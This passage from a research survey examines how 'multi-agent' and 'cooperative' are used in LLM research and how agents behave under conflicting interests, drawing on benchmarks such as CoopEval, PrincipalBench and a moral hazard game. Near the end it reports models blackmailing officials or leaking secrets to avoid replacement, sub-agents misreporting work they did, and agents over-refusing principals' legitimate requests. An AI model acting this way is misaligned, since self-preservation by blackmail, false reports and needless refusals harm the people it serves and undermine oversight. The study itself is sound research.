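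Guo and colleagues' division between problem solving and simulation looks more promising, but it doesn't cover every case. It sorts systems by whether researchers want a finished piece of work or a chance to watch what happens. Software teams count as problem solving, while games such as Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest, count as simulation. A traveller's agent that books a real room from a hotel's agent fits neither category. The two agents have no joint task, and the booking isn't a simulation because someone has to pay for it. Very few agents were doing this in 2024, so the gap may partly reflect what there was to survey.

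Chen and colleagues recognize two purposes for communication between agents. One is collaboration, in which agents pool what they know and act more like a single system. The other is consensus, in which their behaviour or strategies become more alike. A hotel's agent that tells the traveller only two rooms are left, in order to hurry them, has neither purpose. Yet Chen and colleagues also discuss how to measure bidders' skill in an auction and how often players win at Werewolf, two settings where such messages would be normal.

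The definitions have not narrowed steadily from year to year. Adimulam's 2026 definition, which requires shared objectives, is about as narrow as the one in *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms*. Bădică and colleagues take a broader view because they start from the older literature, which describes an agent as something that acts without direct control, responds to changes around it, takes the initiative, and interacts with other agents or people. None of these properties requires a shared goal. Bădică and colleagues regard "agentic" and "multi-agentic" as new buzzwords for a long-established field, and suggest that "distributed LLM applications" would describe many current systems more accurately than "multi-agent systems".

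Some developers have also applied the newer meaning to earlier multi-agent systems. *Nexus* (Sami, ul Islam and colleagues, 2025) presents an orchestration framework from the company PrimisAI. It describes traditional multi-agent systems as agents that pursue "a common goal", and distinguishes them from distributed problem solving by their greater autonomy. Durfee and Rosenschein had instead treated a common goal as a possible mark of distributed problem solving rather than of multi-agent systems.

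Sami and colleagues also offer a likely explanation for such changes, which is that much of the recent work developed alongside the older research, or even independently of it. Developers wanted a practical way to connect several language models, and they could adopt the name "multi-agent system" without knowing that researchers had argued over what it should cover.

### The complaint from the older field

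La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* that much of the new literature has adopted the vocabulary of multi-agent systems while ignoring the principles behind it. In their slides, they call this "A Misappropriation of Terminology". Wooldridge, whose textbook Li and colleagues had cited, is a co-author of the paper, which appeared in the position-paper track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper makes four criticisms.

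The first is that language models are not social agents. Developers train each model alone to answer users' requests, then rely on prompts or an orchestrator to make several of them cooperate. In the older field, a social agent can work out what others want, negotiate with them and persuade them to help. La Malfa and colleagues add that some supposed teams do little more than take a majority vote among separate answers. They want developers to train models in cooperation and competition from the start, so that the models learn to anticipate and respond to other agents.

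La Malfa and colleagues' second criticism concerns environments. They examined about 110 papers on benchmarks and evaluation, published from 2023 to April 2025. In most, each agent had information about only part of the situation, and the environment always responded to the same action in the same way. Agents can still behave unpredictably in such an environment. A developer can program an alarm to go off whenever something dangerous happens, but can't guarantee that a language model will react to it correctly. The vast majority of the papers also presented the environment as text, which suits language models but makes it harder to include robots or other kinds of software.

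La Malfa and colleagues also mention CAMEL. They blame its swapped roles and endless exchanges on relying too much on free text, which is ambiguous and loses information. Li and colleagues had described the same failures as challenges of Cooperative AI. Neither diagnosis involves agents with conflicting interests.

The third criticism is about timing and language. Agents in most language-model teams take turns, or work in parallel and then report back. In an asynchronous system, each agent works at its own pace, so it may, for example, receive new data before it has finished with the last batch and have to store the new data or ask the sender to wait. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works that explicitly model or discuss asynchronous interaction. For scale, they point to an online list of more than 1,400 articles on language-model agents, but they did not examine the whole list, so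 the two figures can't be used to calculate a percentage.

They also object to agents normally communicating in plain language. "A car is coming" may be information, a warning or an order to get off the road. Researchers in the 1990s designed formal languages in which a message's form shows whether it is a statement or a request.

Finally, La Malfa and colleagues criticise claims about emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that a group shows but its members do not show on their own. Of the more than 60 papers they found that mention it, only a few define a clear way to measure it, while most describe the most striking results from running the agents. Without a measure, it is hard to distinguish real coordination from coincidence, or from something a capable model would have done anyway.

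Conflicting interests are relevant to the first criticism, because a social agent must be able to compete and negotiate as well as help, but they have little to do with the other three. The travel company could address most of the criticisms by letting its agents work at their own pace, giving them a formal language and measuring what the group achieves, and it would still have a team with one principal. The traveller's agent and the hotel's agent might exchange ordinary text messages in strict turns, which La Malfa and colleagues would criticise, but they would still disagree about the price.

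The counts have the same limitation. La Malfa and colleagues counted papers on environments, asynchrony and emergence, but not papers on mixed motives or agents with different principals. Their figures support the claim that the new research neglects parts of the old, but don't measure how much it neglects conflict.

### Several meanings of "cooperation"

Nandi and Eliott are concerned with a different distinction, between cooperation and coordination. They found that researchers have used "cooperation" in several ways that do not agree:

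- Ming Tan, in 1993, called learning agents cooperative if they share what they observe, what they have experienced or what they have learned.
- Boutilier and later researchers used the term for agents that have the same interests.
- In work on the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent cooperates if it chooses the action that is good for both players, even if it is only following a fixed rule.
- Huhns and Stephens, in 1999, treated coordination as the general term. On their account, cooperation is coordination between agents that are not opponents, and negotiation is coordination between agents that compete or look after themselves.

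Suppose the traveller's agent and the hotel's agent settle on €150. By Boutilier's definition they are not cooperative agents, because their interests differ. Huhns and Stephens would call this negotiation. Someone used to the Prisoner's Dilemma might say they cooperated, since each accepted a compromise that left both better off. By Tan's definition, the traveller's agent would have been more cooperative if it had revealed the €180 limit at the start, but that would have served the traveller poorly.

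Nandi and Eliott worry that people will mistake coordination for cooperation, and then mistake cooperation for good moral character. In their example, robots harvesting a field together may look as if they are helping each other when each is only following a preset path that keeps it out of the others' way. Two researchers could watch the same system and disagree about whether it is cooperating.

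People may also expect a "cooperative" machine to make sacrifices, because cooperation among humans can mean giving something up to help others with no guarantee of getting anything back. An agent that maximises a shared score makes no such sacrifice, since whatever helps the team also raises its own score. A firm that buys such an agent because it performed well in "cooperative" tests might be surprised by how it behaves when helping others requires a sacrifice.

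Nandi and Eliott's argument is conceptual. They don't count how often researchers use each meaning, and they decline to propose their own definitions. But they cite research by Langer and colleagues, who found that the terms used for an algorithmic system can bias how people judge it. That research was about automated decision-making, so it only suggests that words such as "cooperative" and "multi-agent" might have a similar effect.

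### Does it matter?

The double meanings can cause confusion over names, research fields and evidence. The critics' concerns have good replies, but some are answered better than others.

**Central orchestration is enough for many tasks.** La Malfa and colleagues make this counterargument themselves. A company that wants a trip booked needs the right flight and hotel, and an orchestrator following a fixed sequence of steps can provide them. Giving the agents more independence could only make them harder to control. Frameworks from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI follow this approach, and La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge the argument that most practical tasks don't need an open environment. Developers may also overcome the models' poor memory and tendency to invent facts while still using plain language.

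Even the cost of all that text may be manageable. La Malfa and colleagues cite one method that cut token use by 28% to 73% by removing unnecessary communication, although it needed expensive training that did not carry over to other tasks. OpenAI's centrally directed work on the Navier–Stokes problem has since strengthened the case for orchestration.

This is a convincing answer to much of La Malfa and colleagues' complaint. It gives developers a reason to treat orchestration as a separate subject with its own methods, though it does not help a reader work out what "multi-agent" means in a given paper. It also implies that evidence about teams is less useful for judging agents with different owners. If a team succeeds because an orchestrator directs its agents, its success depends on an authority that the traveller and the hotel do not have.

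A word's meaning can broaden without doing harm, because researchers often use one word for several things and rely on context to make the meaning clear. Li and colleagues, for example, needed only one sentence to tell readers that their agents had common interests. A broad name can even be useful. Teams and rivals share some problems, such as lost messages and private information, and people working on one may find a method that helps with the other, which they might miss if researchers insisted on separate names.

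This reply is mostly right about the names themselves. A paper can remove the ambiguity by defining its terms near the start, and trying to correct how everyone else uses them would take more effort than it is worth. Confusion between the two fields is a bigger problem. Someone who searches for work on "cooperative AI" will find both studies of agents that keep thanking each other and studies of bargaining, and will have to read enough of each to tell them apart.

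It is less clear whether the wider meaning leads people to misuse evidence. Nandi and Eliott support their warning with hypothetical cases such as the harvest robots. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* could easily mislead someone when it cites experiments in reaching consensus as evidence that language models can "negotiate and align on shared goals". A hotel manager might conclude that the models are ready to negotiate room rates, but agents trying to reach a consensus have less reason to hide their limits or bluff than agents arguing over a price. No one is known to have made this mistake, though it remains a risk.

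**Research on multi-agent systems began with teams.** In *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, a keynote at the field's main conference, Wooldridge (2026) describes the field's original metaphor as a team of experts who each know something different and together solve a problem that none of them could solve alone. The field was first called "cooperative distributed problem solving", and it later broadened to include everything that can happen when AI systems interact. Wooldridge says language models have given "new life to our old dream". One example is Google DeepMind's co-Scientist, whose structure is exactly what researchers imagined decades ago.

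On this account, developers who build teams of language models are returning to where the field started. This is a strong argument for calling these teams "multi-agent", especially since Wooldridge also helped write the complaint about misused terminology. The two positions are compatible, because La Malfa and colleagues object that the new agents lack independence and social skills, and a team of experts could have both.

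Teamwork is the older idea, but the name "multi-agent systems" at first referred to work on agents with their own goals. The team meaning of "cooperative" has clearer historical support. The word was part of the field's first name, and Boutilier used it for agents with common interests more than twenty years before Dafoe and colleagues gave it a wider meaning. Li and colleagues therefore used "cooperative" in an established sense. If they made a mistake, it was applying that sense to "Cooperative AI", which by 2023 was the name of a research programme with broader aims.

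Wooldridge's history also weakens the complaint that the two fields are being blurred, because research on teams and research on self-interested agents have shared conferences and textbooks for decades. But whichever meaning of "multi-agent" came first, a hotel still can't infer from good results with co-Scientist how its agent will bargain with a traveller's.

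## How language-model agents behave when their interests conflict

A hotel manager who wants to know how an agent will bargain can learn from how well the same model works in a team only if good teamwork predicts what the model does when the other side wants something different.

### What a fair comparison would change

An experimenter could find out by running the same model in a team and against an agent with other interests, changing as little as possible in between. Suppose two agents arrange a hotel stay. In both runs they use the same model and booking tools and may send the same number of messages. Three things differ:

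- **Payoffs.** In the team, both agents score whatever the booking is worth to the traveller and the hotel together. In the conflict, each scores only its own side's gain.
- **Private information.** In the team, both agents know that the traveller would pay €180 and the hotel would accept €120. In the conflict, each knows only its own side's limit.
- **Whom the agent serves.** In the team, both agents answer to the travel company. In the conflict, one answers to the traveller and the other to the hotel.

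Changing all three at once would show whether the agents behave differently, but not why. The experimenter would also need runs that change one thing at a time. For example, if two agents have the same payoff but can't see each other's limits, any loss comes from missing information, not conflict. It would also help to check that the model can work out a good price when it has all the facts, since an agent that can't may fail for that reason alone.

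No published study appears to have made this full comparison. Four studies from 2026 come close because they test the same models on something like teamwork and something like conflict.

### Do good teammates handle conflict well?

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 standard games. The models scored similarly, between 0.62 and 0.85, in coordination games, where players mainly need to make compatible choices. They differed much more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. Because coordination scores barely differ between models, a buyer can't use them to predict which models will cooperate.

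Matching another player's choice is a very simple kind of teamwork, though. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on eight aspects of teamwork, including sharing information, taking the initiative and checking work left by another model. Each model joined a small group in which one teammate followed a script designed to cause a problem. The researchers counted only tasks that the model could solve alone.

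One of the eight aspects was handling conflict. In one task, two groups share food, water and firewood for a camping trip, and the other group's leader demands the water and firewood for a sick grandfather. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best split, worth 39 points to the two groups together, but accepted one worth 37 when the leader threatened to walk away. Five leading models always found the best split when they worked alone and knew both sides' needs. They found it in 84% of runs with an ordinary teammate and in 14% with a pushy one.

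Models that scored higher on handling conflict tended to score lower on each of the other seven aspects, with correlations from −0.43 to −0.23. Those seven aspects all correlated positively with one another, at 0.59 or higher. Nemotron 3 Ultra came second to last overall but had the highest conflict score, 53 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5, which came fourth overall, scored 8 on conflict.

The evidence that good teammates make poor negotiators is weak. Correlations of this size could arise by chance among 18 models. They also depend on the scoring, which gave half a point for holding firm without reaching the best deal, something the weaker models did more often. How often a model reached the best deal was unrelated to its other scores. Giving in also did the group little harm, since deals made after giving in were worth 93% of the best possible total, compared with 90% for deals made after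 holding firm.

The models also had instructions to maximize the joint score, so only the scripted teammate pursued its own interests. A hotel would care more about how the other 37 points were divided between the two sides than about the two points lost.

Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, came closer to changing only the goals. They tested seven models in a simulated house where agents could enter only some of the rooms and send only a few messages. The agents shared a goal in every task, and in half the tasks each agent also had a private goal. Gemini-Pro solved 53.0% of the easier tasks with only a shared goal and 22.2% of those with private goals, but Gemini-Flash's success rate hardly changed (43.9% and 40.7%). On the harder tasks, four of the seven models did slightly better with private goals, although every model solved less than 10% of either kind.

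The two settings differed more clearly in how agents failed than in how they scored. When agents had only a shared goal, they usually failed because a useful fact never reached the agent that needed it. When they also had private goals, they had to decide whether to share a fact. Some announced their private goal at once, which let others block it, and some pursued it so hard that they damaged the shared task. An agent that has learned to pass on everything useful could therefore do well in a team and badly in a negotiation. The conflict was milder than a dispute over a price, because the private goals did not directly oppose the shared one.

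*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested whether models' behaviour in economic games predicts how well they work in teams. The researchers had 41 models play six games, then used the same models in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Behaviour in the games predicted the quality of the reports, even after the researchers controlled for general ability, but more cooperative play did not always predict better reports. Models that drew heavily on a shared pool to improve their own work in one game later wrote worse reports by every measure. In another game, where everyone's payoff depended on whoever made the least effort, the models that tried hardest later wrote reports that were more accurate but less complete and of lower quality.

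So the link between teamwork and behaviour under conflict is positive on some measures and negative on others, and none of these studies changes only the agents' interests. Until one does, a model's good record in teams is not evidence of how well it will negotiate. The hotel needs tests in which the other side's interests conflict with the hotel's.

### CoopEval: four dilemmas and four ways out

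Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told every model to maximise its own points. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played each other in every combination and made more than 50,000 decisions in all. The four main games are social dilemmas, in which a player can cooperate or "defect" by choosing the selfish option:

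- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.
- **Traveller's Dilemma.** Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. Undercutting by a dollar pays, which drives both down to $2.
- **Trust Game.** One player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return. If they invest and share, each gets 10. If the second player keeps the return, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. An investor who expects this won't invest, and both end up with 4.
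- **Public Goods Game.** Three players decide whether to contribute to a common fund. Each gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. A player who lets the other two contribute gets 2.

When the models played each game only once, the newer ones almost always defected, with or without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the Public Goods Game, where it contributed about a fifth of the time. The models' average payoff was 0.072 on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

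Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how each works.

With **repetition**, the same players meet again, and each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so they play five rounds on average. Suppose one player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects in every later round. If the other player always cooperates, it earns 2 a round, or 10 in total on average. If it always defects, it earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 7 in total on average.

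With **reputation**, players change partners every round but can see how a new partner behaved before. In a fuller version, they can also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, and so on.

With **mediation**, a player can let a third party choose its move by a rule that everyone knows. For example, the third party might cooperate if both players delegate and defect otherwise. Delegating then never earns less than defecting, and it earns 2 instead of 1 if the other player also delegates.

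With **contracts**, the players agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a defector has to pay the other player 2, a lone defector ends up with 1 and its partner with 2. If both defect, their payments cancel out and each ends up with 1. Cooperating therefore earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

The models wrote the mediators' rules and the contracts themselves, then voted on which to use.

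| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Changing partners, with each partner's record | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Changing partners, with fuller records | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common, as they might if customers switched to whichever agent did best. This selection removed the little cooperation that existed when there was no mechanism, but removed most of the defectors when there was one.

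Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support full cooperation between selfish players, so the gaps in the table reflect how well the models used them. Changing partners reduced cooperation the most, and giving the models more information reduced it further. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. These results matter for a traveller's agent, which may deal with a different hotel on every trip.

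In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts work well because they make the new incentives explicit, whereas an agent has to interpret a partner's record. Tewolde also warns against ranking whole families of mechanisms on this evidence. A reputation system might do better if the agents first agreed on what counts as good behaviour.

The average score can also be high when the models' individual scores are uneven. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.557. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

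CoopEval found near-total defection, while Affonso measured 71.5% cooperation in another Claude model under different conditions. Affonso's models played the Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds, and the paper's sample prompt contains no instruction to maximise one's own points. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. How an agent treats its partner therefore depends on the model, its instructions and whether the two will meet again.

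### The Concordia contest: unfamiliar partners

Agents in the 2024 Concordia contest could persuade each other in conversation, unlike CoopEval's players, which choose from a short list of moves. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest. The 25 teams entered agents that all ran on the same small model, Gemma 2, and competed by writing the software around it, such as its memory and the way it processed observations.

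The agents acted out five kinds of situation in text:

- Contestants on a reality show discuss their plans, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- Friends choose a pub. They want to be together but have different favourites, and a pub may unexpectedly be closed.
- Fruit merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide whether to strike. If enough of them do, everyone's wages rise, but anyone who keeps working gets paid in the meantime.
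- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and their elders have to keep other influential villagers on side.

The organisers gave the teams practice scenarios but kept the final scenarios and the other characters' strategies secret. They tested each agent as both a "resident" and a "visitor". In the resident test, copies of the agent made up most of the group and a few strangers joined them, which showed whether cooperation survived when a newcomer refused to join in. In the visitor test, the agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the strangers' habits. An agent's score reflected how many members of the group ended up cooperating.

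The average score was 0.426 out of 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Agents scored about 10 to 20 percentage points lower where they needed to persuade others, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the baseline in their skill at persuasion, while the worst were especially poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

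An agent in the strike scenario needs both skills, because it has to win over hesitant colleagues and put pressure on those who keep working. The travel company's agents rarely have to do either, because the orchestrator assigns the work and the developers can replace an agent that doesn't do its share.

The scores are a poor guide to current models. Gemma 2 was small even by 2024 standards and sometimes produced meaningless replies. Several entrants also did much better on the practice scenarios than in the final, which suggests they had tuned their agents too closely to the examples.

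### PrincipalBench: whose side the agent is on

Unlike a merchant in Concordia, which bargains for itself, a hotel's agent bargains for someone outside the conversation, so it can also fail by losing track of whom it represents. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench to measure this. In each of its 75 tasks, a principal gives the agent private instructions, and the agent then talks separately to someone else. In one task, the principal is selling a car for $15,000 but would accept $12,000. She tells the agent not to reveal this or show that she is keen to sell.

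| Failure | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Leakage** | Reveals a secret in conversation | Tells the buyer that the seller would take $12,000 |
| **Capitulation** | Gives up the principal's position under pressure | Accepts $11,500 when the buyer threatens to leave |
| **Posture** | Weakens the principal's position without stating a secret | Remarks that the seller seems "pretty motivated" |
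| **Authoring** | Puts a secret or concession into a document | Writes "willing to take $12k" in the advertisement |
| **Moderation** | Betrays a third party's confidence | Names the other witnesses to an incident at work |
| **Sanity** | Refuses the principal's own reasonable request | Won't summarise the seller's own notes for her |

The last failure is there so that an agent can't get a perfect score by refusing everything.

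Li and Shi blame the first few failures on the habit of helping whoever is speaking. A chatbot normally talks only to its principal, so helping the speaker also serves the principal. In the car sale, the agent represents the seller but talks to the buyer. A frank answer to "What's the lowest you'd take?" helps the buyer and could cost the seller up to $3,000. Li and Shi also connect capitulation with sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human approval to defer to the person they are talking to. The explanation is plausible, but the benchmark only counts failures, so it can't show that this kind of training causes them.

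Of the 13 models tested, nine failed in fewer than 20% of cases. GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, and GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%. The last three leaked secrets in only 3% of cases but refused legitimate requests in 67%. The nine models that failed least often leaked secrets in 12%. Ranking the models by leaks alone would have nearly reversed their order.

Li and Shi also wrote a prompt that tells the agent to treat the other side as a stranger whose urgency may be a tactic. It cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25% to 12%, but it either had no effect on the models that already refused too much or made them worse. With the prompt, one agent also refused requests from the person it was working for in 9 of 12 tests designed to check for this. Labelling each message with its sender reduced that to 3.

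None of the methods Li and Shi tried produced an agent that rarely leaked and rarely refused. They argue that the trade-off is inherent in the problem, and point to a similar experience at Anthropic. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents, and found that this training had contributed to dishonesty. Opus 4.8, trained without it, was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. However, that is a different trade-off, between honesty and toughness, and most of Li and Shi's own attempts involved small models with 8 billion parameters. Better training may still reduce both leaking and refusing.

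PrincipalBench also doesn't test the same models on ordinary tasks with a single user, which is the comparison that matters most here. Without it, Li and Shi can't tell whether GPT-5 refused because of the conflict or because it is generally cautious.

### Testing properties instead of games

The Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that experiments with simple games can show how agents will behave in real dealings. The games leave out much of what makes those dealings difficult, while more realistic scenarios make it hard to tell whether an agent is cooperative or just clever. Language models may also choose differently when an experimenter words the same payoffs differently, and their training data probably includes discussions of the famous games. Some models are too poor at pursuing goals for their choices to mean much, and others may behave differently because they recognise a test.

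CoopEval supports part of this. Its models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or common in training data. The point about weak goals fits GPT-4o, which sometimes worked out the best move and then chose at random to stay unpredictable. It fits the newer models less well, since most of their written reasoning was about their own payoffs and what a rational opponent would do.

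Whether models respond properly to incentives is less clear. When the researchers varied the chance of another round from 70% to 90%, cooperation between regular partners hardly changed. That is reasonable, because against the unforgiving partner described earlier, cooperating pays whenever the chance p is above one half:

2 / (1 − p) > 3 + p / (1 − p)

With changing partners, however, the models cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, even though they then had less to gain from a good reputation. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar insensitivity to incentives. In a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a possible loss, the agents' behaviour did not vary with the risk of that loss.

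The Foundation proposes studying the properties that make agents cooperate or fail to. Researchers would find out how each property affects the outcome when agents meet, and separately measure how far a given agent has it. The suggested properties fall into five groups:

- **Motives:** whose interests the agent serves, and whether it would accept a loss to help others or to see them do worse.
- **Understanding of itself and others:** whether it can predict what others will do and judge whom to trust.
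- **Communication and commitment:** whether it can protect private information, persuade or deceive, and whether it keeps a promise that has become costly.
- **Norms:** whether it recognises and follows a group's rules, and acts against those who break them.
- **Strategy:** whether it pursues its goals consistently, looks for deals that benefit everyone and avoids being exploited.

The Foundation does not claim that all of these are desirable. Researchers also need to distinguish what an agent can do from what it tends to do, since an agent that can deceive may rarely do so.

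Testing one property at a time lets researchers use many different tasks, so that no single wording decides the result, and some of those tasks may be harder to recognise as tests. PrincipalBench's leakage tasks and Concordia's skill labels already partly take this approach. The list of properties may omit or misdefine something important, so the Foundation would keep simulated encounters to check whether agents with known properties behave as predicted.

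Affonso's results give some reason to measure properties separately. Models that cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not demand less when bargaining, so behavior in one mixed-motive game may not predict behavior in another. Results for one model may also not hold for the same developer's later models. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. A hotel that had tested its agent would have to test it again whenever the developer replaced the model.

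## Conflicts of interest inside a team with one owner

Suppose the travel company's searcher reports that it has compared ten hotels, when in fact it looked at only two. The planner can't tell this from the report. The company owns both agents, so a mistake may seem the obvious explanation, but there are others, and each calls for a different repair:

- **Assigned payoffs.** The developers score the searcher on how quickly it finishes, so skipping hotels raises its score.
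- **Goals acquired in training.** The model has learned to make its work look complete, even when its instructions ask for something else.
- **Error.** The searcher lost track of which hotels it had looked at.

If the cause is an error, the searcher has no interest of its own and would do the job properly if it could. In the other two cases, the searcher works partly against the company.

### The orchestrator as an employer

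In economics, a principal-agent problem can arise when one person (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) who knows more about it and may want something different. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* applies this idea to an orchestrator and its sub-agents, with the orchestrator as the principal.

One form of the problem is hidden information, or adverse selection. The seller of a used car knows whether it is defective, but the buyer does not. Buyers therefore won't pay extra for a good car, and owners of good cars stop selling. In a team of language models, the orchestrator may not know whether a sub-agent is as reliable as it appears.

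The other form is hidden action, or moral hazard, which the paper illustrates with a goldmine. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds, but the employer sees only the gold, not the effort. On a fixed wage, the miner gains nothing by working hard and so doesn't. The miner has no other job to go to, so the employer sets the wage at zero and expects a profit of $1,000. If the employer instead pays $100 for each good find, hard work raises the miner's expected pay by about $33, just enough to make up for the effort, and the employer's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

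An employer who could watch the miner would not need the bonus, but watching can be expensive. An orchestrator also has trouble monitoring its sub-agents, because each one reads text that the orchestrator hasn't seen and may not reveal the reasoning behind its answer. The orchestrator could ask for everything, but several sub-agents can easily produce more text than fits into its context, and having to review all their work would leave little reason to delegate.

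A subordinate agent can also lack information that the lead agent has. In the experiments of *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a lead agent can refuse a task, pass it on unchanged, or pass on a version that leaves out sensitive context. The subordinate sees only the instruction it receives, so it might help with something it would have refused if it had known the whole task, even if it has no goal of its own.

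### From hidden work to a separate interest

The argument is that the orchestrator can't see everything because sub-agents receive information it doesn't, and keeping it fully informed would take considerable resources. This implies that some relevant information stays hidden, but not that the sub-agents and the orchestrator have different goals. The paper accepts this and calls the information gap "not problematic" when incentives align. The members of Pynadath and Tambe's teams also had private information, but they had no reason to lie because they shared one reward.

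The miner in the goldmine example slacks off because hard work is tiring and the wage doesn't make up for it. A searcher that skips eight hotels saves the travel company's tokens, not its own. It has a comparable reason to slack off only if the developers' scoring or the model's training makes it act as though effort were a burden.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) explains that an agent paid per token gains by writing more than necessary, and that it can cut its costs by secretly using a cheaper model. If an outside firm runs the agent and keeps the money, that firm is a separate principal. The travel company's own searcher doesn't have these incentives because it keeps no money.

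*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* cites research on scheming as evidence that models have goals of their own. Scheming means that an AI system secretly pursues goals its principal does not share. In simulations by Lynch and colleagues, models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The principal-agent paper describes such behaviour in economists' terms. It is moral hazard when a model works against its principal now and hides it, and adverse selection when a model behaves well until it has won enough trust.

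These experiments are a good reason not to assume that every model shares its principal's goals. But the best-studied cases involve conflict between a model and the people it works for, and Lynch and colleagues' scenarios included a threat to the model or a conflict between goals, neither of which a searcher comparing hotels normally faces. The paper describes its extension to models that supervise other models as forward-looking.

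It also answers the objection that language models may not be rational enough for economic theory. It argues that the theory may suit them better than it suits people, because developers train them to optimise an objective. That is a fair reason to use the mathematics, but it doesn't show which objective a trained model pursues when it works as someone's searcher.

### When helping a partner is costly

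An experimenter can create a conflict on purpose and see how models respond. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, did this with a game in which each agent has to choose from a list of options. One option is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. In the two-player version, the game runs as follows:

1. Each agent either answers an easy question of its own, which earns 0.35, or pays 0.10 to learn its partner's unsafe option. It can't do both.
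2. An agent that paid for the information can post an anonymous warning.
3. Each agent picks an option. A correct choice earns it 0.15, and each agent gets another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

In the standard version, the unsafe option always looks best, so an agent without a warning is likely to pick it. If both agents pay to help each other, each gets 0.55. If only one helps, the helper loses 0.10 and its partner gets 0.50. If neither helps, each gets 0.35. At this price, an agent therefore does better by helping, provided that its partner helps too.

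At a price of 0.20, the game is a social dilemma. Two agents that help each other get 0.45 each, but an agent that lets its partner do all the helping still gets 0.50. Malenfant calculates that this incentive not to help begins at a price of 0.15. Above 0.30, the pair as a whole does better if both agents answer their own questions.

Team success alone wouldn't show where things went wrong, so Malenfant also measured how often agents paid for information, how often useful information reached the partner, and how often agents replied in the required format. These are some of the results at the standard price of 0.10:

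| Model | Paid for information | Passed it on | Valid format | Team success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 88.9% | 100.0% | 77.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.1% | 51.1% | 44.4% | 22.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 26.7% | 2.2% | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.8% | 9.2% | 60.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 6.8% | 0.1% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

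Gemma would pay for information but rarely managed to pass it on. Mistral NeMo hardly ever replied in the right format, so its results are weak evidence of whether it would help. The last column alone would make both models look uncooperative.

As the price of information rose, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly kept paying for it until helping no longer benefited the pair. It paid 98.9% of the time at a price of 0.15, 70.0% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40. A purely selfish agent would have stopped helping above 0.15.

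In another experiment, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour and varied the agent's share of the reward for team success. The total reward stayed the same, so helping always benefited the pair. Helping benefited the agent only if its share was above 0.35 plus the price, or 0.45 at a price of 0.10. Sol always helped when its share was just above this threshold and never when it was just below. Nemotron 3 Ultra did almost exactly the same. Sol therefore acted in the pair's interest in one experiment and in its own in the other, depending on how Malenfant set up the payoffs.

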